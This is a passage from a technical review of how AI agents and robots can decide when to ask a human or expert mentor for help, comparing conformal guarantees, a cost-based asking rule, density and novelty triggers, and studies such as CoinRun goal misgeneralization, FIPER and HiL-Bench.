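Two standard statistical methods give guarantees that need no hypothesis class and work with almost any score, including feature density. Conformal prediction attaches a set of labels to each input, and the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, say 95%. It needs a calibration set of labelled inputs that the model has not trained on. With DDU's Gaussians, the steps could be:

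1. For each of 999 calibration inputs, compute the density of its features under the Gaussian of its correct class.
2. Sort these densities from highest to lowest and take the 950th as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, include every class whose Gaussian gives its features at least this density.

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the set has at least a 95% chance of containing it. An agent could act when the set contains exactly one label, and ask for help when the set is empty or contains several. It then acts wrongly on at most 5% of all inputs. The error rate among its actions can be higher, up to 12.5% if it acts on only 40% of all inputs.

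In selective prediction with a guaranteed error rate, the designer picks a cut-off on the score and tests the classifier on held-out inputs above it. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 300 such inputs, its error rate above the cut-off is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the designer fixed the cut-off before the test. This guarantee is valid even if the score is random, so it is not evidence that the score measures what the agent does not know. With a worse score, however, the agent has to decline more inputs to reach the same error rate.

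These guarantees hold on average over inputs. If the set never contains the correct label for a subgroup making up 2% of inputs, the overall rate is still 95% as long as the set contains the correct label for 96.9% of the others. Calibrating separately for each known group fixes this for those groups, but a smaller subgroup within one of them can still have a lower rate than the group's average.

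A guarantee for every input would be much stronger, but it is impossible without further assumptions. If the labels are numbers and the inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 95% coverage at each individual input, for every possible distribution, would have to return intervals of infinite average length. A new input almost surely has no exact match in the data, so its label could be anything unless some assumption connects it to the others. The hypothesis class in KWIK and the sensitivity constant of Plaut and colleagues are such assumptions. They allow guarantees about a single input, but those guarantees can fail if the assumptions are false.

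In KWIK, δ = 0.05 is the chance that anything goes wrong during the whole run, whereas in conformal prediction the 5% applies to each decision. If an agent's errors were independent and it was wrong on 5% of its decisions, it would get through a hundred decisions without an error only 0.6% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not when one error is irreversible.

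Both methods also need new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and an agent's own actions can change that distribution. A patrol robot calibrated on daytime photographs may go out at night, and neither method would then bound its error rate. Weighting each calibration input by the ratio of its density under the new distribution to its density under the old one can correct for such a shift. But the agent would need to know that ratio for the states it is about to enter, and no weighting of daytime photographs can make them represent nights. KWIK avoids the problem because its guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that depends on the learner's earlier answers.

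## Density scores as the trigger for asking

An agent can use a density score to decide when to ask for help, even without a formal guarantee for the method. The designer picks a cut-off, and the agent asks its mentor whenever the density at the current input is below it. Whether this works well depends on how harmful mistakes are and how burdensome questions are, which the density does not measure.

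### The cost rule

Let T(x) be the expected loss if the agent acts at input x, M(x) the expected loss if the mentor decides, and c the cost of asking. Asking costs c + M(x) in total, so the agent should ask when

T(x) − M(x) > c

The left side is the avoidable loss. If the mentor chooses as well as anyone could with the same information, this loss equals the regret, and the rule becomes the epistemic reject option of Franc and Paplham. If the mentor never incurs a loss, it equals all of T(x), including the part due to noise. A doctor who can order a second scan falls in between, because the scan removes some of the noise. How much of the uncertainty justifies asking therefore depends partly on the mentor, which no score computed from the agent's features can reflect.

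Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 100 for an avoidable mistake and 5 for asking a question. It should ask when its chance of an avoidable mistake is above 0.05. The robot has rarely encountered spiral ramps but has mastered them, and its chance of an avoidable mistake on one is 0.01. It has never encountered a glass door, but its network represents one much like an open doorway, so the density is high even though the chance of an avoidable mistake is 0.4. The table shows the expected penalty for four policies.

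| Policy | Ramp | Glass door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Always ask | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Never ask | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Ask at low density | 5 | 40 | 45 |

The density trigger makes the robot ask at the ramp, which wastes 4, but not at the door, where it loses 35 more than it would by asking. This is worse than never asking, which would avoid the waste at the ramp and do no worse at the door. A different cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off that makes the robot ask at the door also makes it ask at the ramp.

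Density works better as a trigger when some states are both unfamiliar and badly learned, such as a flooded corridor. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, 900 are ordinary, with a 0.001 chance of an avoidable mistake. Another 60 are like the ramp, 10 are like the glass door, and 30 are like the flooded corridor, where the chance is 0.4 and the density is low. The total expected loss is 1,750 if the agent never asks, 940 if it asks at low density, and 350 if it follows the cost rule. Asking at low density nearly halves the loss, but most of its remaining excess over the cost rule comes from the ten decisions like the glass door.

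The alarms are worth having if the robot's average chance of an avoidable mistake across the flagged states is above 0.05. That requires about one alarm in ten to come from a state like the flooded corridor. A designer can estimate this average on test data and use it to set the cut-off, but the result holds only for the mix of states in that data. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 survey of safety in robotic manipulation, notes that evidence from interventions is very sensitive to calibration and the choice of threshold. It recommends reporting the detector and the calibration data alongside any intervention rate.

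In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior language model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will finish a task successfully, and hands over to a stronger model when that has the higher expected utility. The simplest version compares handing over now with never handing over, so it can ask too early. For example, if a robot has a 0.1 chance of an avoidable mistake over a whole task, asking now might have a loss of 5 and acting alone an expected loss of 10. But if the next step will show whether things are going wrong while there is still time to ask, the robot can wait and ask only if needed, which reduces the expected loss to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Waiting doesn't help if the next step is the irreversible one.

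The paper's simulations confirm a gap between the simple threshold and the optimal one, and show that the method fails when the model's estimate of its own success is badly calibrated. A density score is not an estimate of success, so using this method would require converting it into one first.

### Learning the wrong goal in a video game

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested triggers for asking on an agent that had learned the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. In the test, the coin could be anywhere. Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor chose its action for that step. The mentor was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in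 random places.

Five of the triggers were calculated from the probabilities or scores that the agent gave to its possible actions, for example their entropy. Trinh and colleagues set the cut-offs at percentiles of the values seen in training, ran the agent on 1,000 levels, and compared triggers that asked equally often. All five did better than not asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had already gone past the coin.

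Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty trigger, Deep SVDD. It trains a network to map the training observations into as small a ball as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. Like a density model, it measures how unusual an observation is, though it does not estimate density. Deep SVDD did clearly better on the agent's internal features than on the raw screen images, where it barely beat the action-based triggers.

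Asking at random steps did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action-based triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions came early enough in the level for the mentor to steer the agent before it missed the coin. Deep SVDD on the features also triggered questions throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between those questions and the appearance of the coin in the middle.

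Two asking policies were trained directly on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do, to find out how much better a trigger could be. Both did far better than every other trigger, and better than the mentor playing alone. The policy that used the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that used only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where the mentor could choose the right jump.

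Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, which limits any trigger built on them. This is feature collapse, and the coin in the middle of the level resembles the glass door. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, since the policy that used the same features did very well. Ledges were presumably common in training, so a novelty score wouldn't be expected to single them out, even though a mentor's advice was most useful there.

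### Nineteen environments and a price on questions

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. Each agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones with a simulated expert available. For each step the expert controlled, the agent lost a share α of the expert's average reward per step. The researchers scored each method at several values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, handing over the whole task earns about zero reward.

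No method was best in more than three environments. Random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's confidence in its actions significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot-arm tasks. Danesh and colleagues recommend these simpler triggers when the change affects the agent's behaviour more than the appearance of its surroundings.

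Their experiments also tested how much of the problem came from the cut-off. Since neither the expert nor the test tasks were available in advance, they chose cut-offs by simulation on the training tasks, in which a weakened copy of the agent asked the original for help. Choosing the cut-offs from real test results instead barely improved performance in most environments. Replacing the triggers with an asking policy trained on the test tasks with reinforcement learning improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

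So the main weakness was the triggers themselves. This fits the example of the ramp and the door, because no cut-off works well on a score that ranks states in the wrong order. But the evidence about feature density is indirect, because neither study tested a density model like DDU, and Deep SVDD may be a weaker detector.

### Robots and language models

The effort of answering a robot's request also depends on what it asks for. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot first asks a clarifying question in words, which is easy to answer, and requests physical help only when none of the actions it can generate would achieve the task. In simulation, its intervention rate was 0.058, compared with 0.20 when a person watched and stepped in as needed and 0.27 when the robot asked whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed. Part of this advantage comes from counting a clarifying question as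 a single intervention step. That is reasonable if answering is much easier than steering the robot arm, but the rates then depend on this counting choice as well as on how well each trigger times the interventions.

Other robots ask for help based on uncertainty in their outputs. *INSIGHT* (2025) does this with models that turn images and instructions into robot commands, one token (a small unit of output) at a time, using the uncertainty of those tokens. Unlike input density, token uncertainty concerns what the robot is about to do, but it can be low even when the robot is wrong.

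Language models can apply the cost rule directly by estimating the probability that they are right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested this on records of human decisions in demand forecasting, content recommendation, content moderation, loan approval and driving. The models differed widely in how high this probability had to be before they acted, and neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted the threshold. Their estimates of their own accuracy were also miscalibrated, in ways that varied between models. Changing the prompt helped mainly reasoning models. The cost rule therefore works well only if the probability is accurate, whether it comes from a density or from the model's own estimate.

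*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores language-model agents on the questions they ask. Precision (P) is the share of an agent's questions that are relevant, and recall (R) is the share of the obstacles in its task that the questions address. The benchmark combines them in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). No model scored consistently high on both precision and recall.

The F1 score weights precision and recall equally, but a useless question and an unresolved obstacle can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a task has ten obstacles. A cautious agent asks ten questions, five of which resolve an obstacle. A talkative agent asks 40, of which nine do. Their F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.36. If a useful question saves 35 and a useless one wastes 4, as in the robot example, the cautious agent saves 155 and the talkative agent saves 191. The talkative agent is more useful here despite its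 lower F1 score, but the order would reverse if a useless question wasted much more.

### Scores and errors under gradual shift

OOD benchmarks usually compare two separate datasets, but an agent's surroundings often change gradually. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether uncertainty scores can identify a network's errors during such changes. They corrupted the CIFAR test images with 15 kinds of synthetic distortion, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They also tested networks that label each pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated scenes changed from midday to dusk and from dry weather to rain.

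The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, averaged over repeated runs. This differs from OOD detection because a score does well only if it is higher on inputs the network gets wrong.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
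| DDU's density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Density did worse than plain softmax entropy in all four tests and worse than chance on the simulated driving scenes. A weaker classifier does not explain this, since the DDU network was 88.4% accurate on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images and the ordinary network 88.2%. Postels and colleagues argue that features contain additional information that makes them a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. They recommend against relying purely on distances or densities in feature space when the uncertainty has to track errors.

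The test puts density at a slight disadvantage because it counts every error, including those that no mentor could avoid. If blur has removed what distinguishes a cat from a dog, softmax entropy should be high, but an epistemic score need not be. DDU also uses entropy when density is high, whereas this test used density alone. But neither point explains the AUROC below 0.5 on the driving scenes, where an agent using density as its trigger would have asked slightly more often about correct predictions than about wrong ones.

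Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They tested a perfect OOD detector, which used the known labels to flag every OOD image and no others. Their 54 test cases combined two types of network, three training datasets, and nine kinds of OOD images per dataset, including new classes, changes such as blur or altered brightness, and images deliberately altered to fool the network.

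Even when the OOD images showed new classes, a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on ordinary images. With other kinds of OOD images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. Since a perfect detector has no estimation error, these results are strong evidence that the limitation is in the target itself, OOD detection. The ranking of six real monitors also changed when they were judged on catching errors instead of detecting OOD images.

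The label "OOD" is not enough to decide when an agent should ask for help. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the unaltered images to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Suppose that a mentor could prevent every error, that the agent loses 5 points for each question, and that it has no other information about the individual images. If the penalty for an error is 100 points, the agent should ask about every image, even the unaltered ones. If the penalty is 10 points, it should ask only at the brightest level.

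Guérin and colleagues also improved a monitor by fitting it only to training images that the network classified correctly. The monitor accepts inputs that fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, and a misclassified image can make a box much larger. Leaving these images out raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77 and barely changed precision. The gain is small but has no real drawback, and misclassified images could also be left out when fitting DDU's Gaussians.

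### Density plus the classifier's uncertainty

The cost rule gives density a specific role when some inputs belong to no known class. Let w(x) be the probability that x is such an input, and suppose that acting on one always leads to an avoidable mistake. Let e(x) be the agent's chance of an avoidable mistake if x does belong to a known class. With mistakes costing 100, the expected avoidable loss is

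100·w(x) + 100·(1 − w(x))·e(x)

By Bayes' rule, w(x) depends on the density ratio p_id(x)/p_ood(x) and on how common new inputs are. Suppose new inputs make up 1% of all inputs and asking carries a penalty of 5. The agent should then ask when the ratio is below 0.24 if e(x) is 0.01, and below 0.96 if e(x) is 0.04. The correct cut-off is four times higher where the classifier is less reliable. If new inputs are ten times rarer, both cut-offs are about ten times lower. A fixed density cut-off accounts for neither the classifier's reliability nor how common new inputs are.

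The method of Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, which gives "none of the above" its own score in the softmax, also accepts more unusual inputs when the classifier is confident. They compared it with a fixed cut-off on ten sets of images, using four novelty scores and networks trained on ImageNet. With the Mahalanobis distance, the score closest to DDU's density, the change in error rate ranged from a reduction of 3.1 percentage points to an increase of 0.2. Across all four scores, the largest reduction was 7.4 points, on nature photographs of new classes, and the largest increase was 1.0 point, on corrupted photographs of known classes. Rejecting an image of a known class and accepting an image of a new one both count as errors.

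The gains are modest partly because the combination corrects only some of density's errors. If the classifier is confident at the ramp, the robot can now act there. But at the glass door the classifier is also confident and the density is high, so the robot still acts. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that the network is also highly confident in some regions with little training data, where the combined method answers whether or not the confidence is justified.

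The method's calibrated probabilities are too inaccurate for an agent to apply the cost rule directly by asking when the probability of the chosen label is below 0.95. With the Mahalanobis distance, the calibration error was still about 20 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 17 on NINCO, a set of photographs of new classes that resemble the known ones. Errors this large make it impossible to distinguish a 0.01 chance that the label is wrong from a 0.10 chance, and the two call for different decisions.

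### Density as one of several triggers

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector based on novelty alone raises an alarm in every new situation, including those the robot can handle. Their system, FIPER, scores novelty and uncertainty about actions separately, and predicts that the robot will fail only if both scores are above their thresholds over a short period.

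The novelty score uses two networks that take the robot's features as input. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to match the first network's outputs on successful runs, so a large mismatch indicates an unfamiliar observation. For the other score, the robot's policy generates many action sequences, and the system measures their entropy. Römer and colleagues use entropy instead of variance because a robot may have several good options. For example, if the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the variance is high even if the robot is sure of both routes.

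FIPER sets its thresholds with conformal prediction on a small number of successful runs, so it needs no examples of failures. The paper reports that across five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods, and distinguished them better from harmless novelty. This supports the view that novelty is more useful with a signal about the agent's actions than without one. But because FIPER requires both signals, it gives no warning when a robot confidently does the wrong thing, however unusual the situation.

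Whether to ask when both triggers fire or when either does depends on how common dangerous states are. Suppose the chance of an avoidable mistake is 0.4 in dangerous states and 0.01 in the rest. Suppose also that each trigger misses 30% of dangerous states and flags 5% of the rest, and that the two triggers' errors are independent. The table gives the extra cost per 1,000 decisions, compared with the cost rule.

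| Share of dangerous states | One trigger | Both must fire | Either may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 715 | 902 | 528 |
| 0.5% | 252 | 99 | 404 |

If dangerous states are common, the robot should ask when either trigger fires, because misses do the most harm. If they are rare, requiring both triggers is better, because most alarms are false. Two scores computed from the same features will tend to fail on the same states, so combining them in practice would help less than the table shows.

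### When a novelty alarm is right anyway

An agent can have good reason to ask about an unfamiliar input even if density does not measure what the agent doesn't know. The case is strongest when mistakes cause very large losses, questions cause small ones, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the regret. The robot's question at the ramp was wasteful because the loss from a mistake was only 100. If the loss were more than 500, asking would be right even with a 0.01 chance of error.

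Higher stakes also make regret harder to estimate accurately enough. If a mistake costs 100,000 and a question costs 5, the robot should ask unless its chance of an avoidable mistake is below 1 in 20,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is that low takes about 60,000 tests without an error. Nobody will have run that many tests on a rare kind of input, so even if the robot has mastered it well enough, the designer cannot know that.

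Safety engineers make a similar argument. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the evidence for a system's safety covers only a specified range of operating conditions, so its guarantees can't be assumed to hold outside that range. Their example is a car developed for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign. The car might read the sign correctly, but nobody has checked. An alarm here means that the safety evidence doesn't cover the situation, and it can be right without any claim about epistemic uncertainty.

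This argument justifies asking when density is low, but not acting without asking when density is high. A mistake at the glass door does more harm as the stakes rise, and the novelty alarm does not prevent it. Hodge and colleagues recognise a related problem, that a model can have learned parts of the specified range badly. A designer who uses a novelty alarm therefore still needs another check on familiar states, such as asking at random or testing for errors there.

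Questions can also burden the mentor. A robot that makes one decision a second and flags 1% of ordinary inputs would ask 36 times an hour even if it met nothing new. If the mentor becomes inattentive and overlooks a share q of the problems, a question at the glass door saves 35 − 40q instead of 35. With q = 0.5, that is 15. Danesh and colleagues warn that frequent questions could be a mental burden for human operators, but their experts were programs, so their experiments could not measure this. They also used a fixed penalty per question, and acknowledge that in practice the penalty would vary with the context and over time. If attention does wear out, each false alarm makes later questions less worthwhile.
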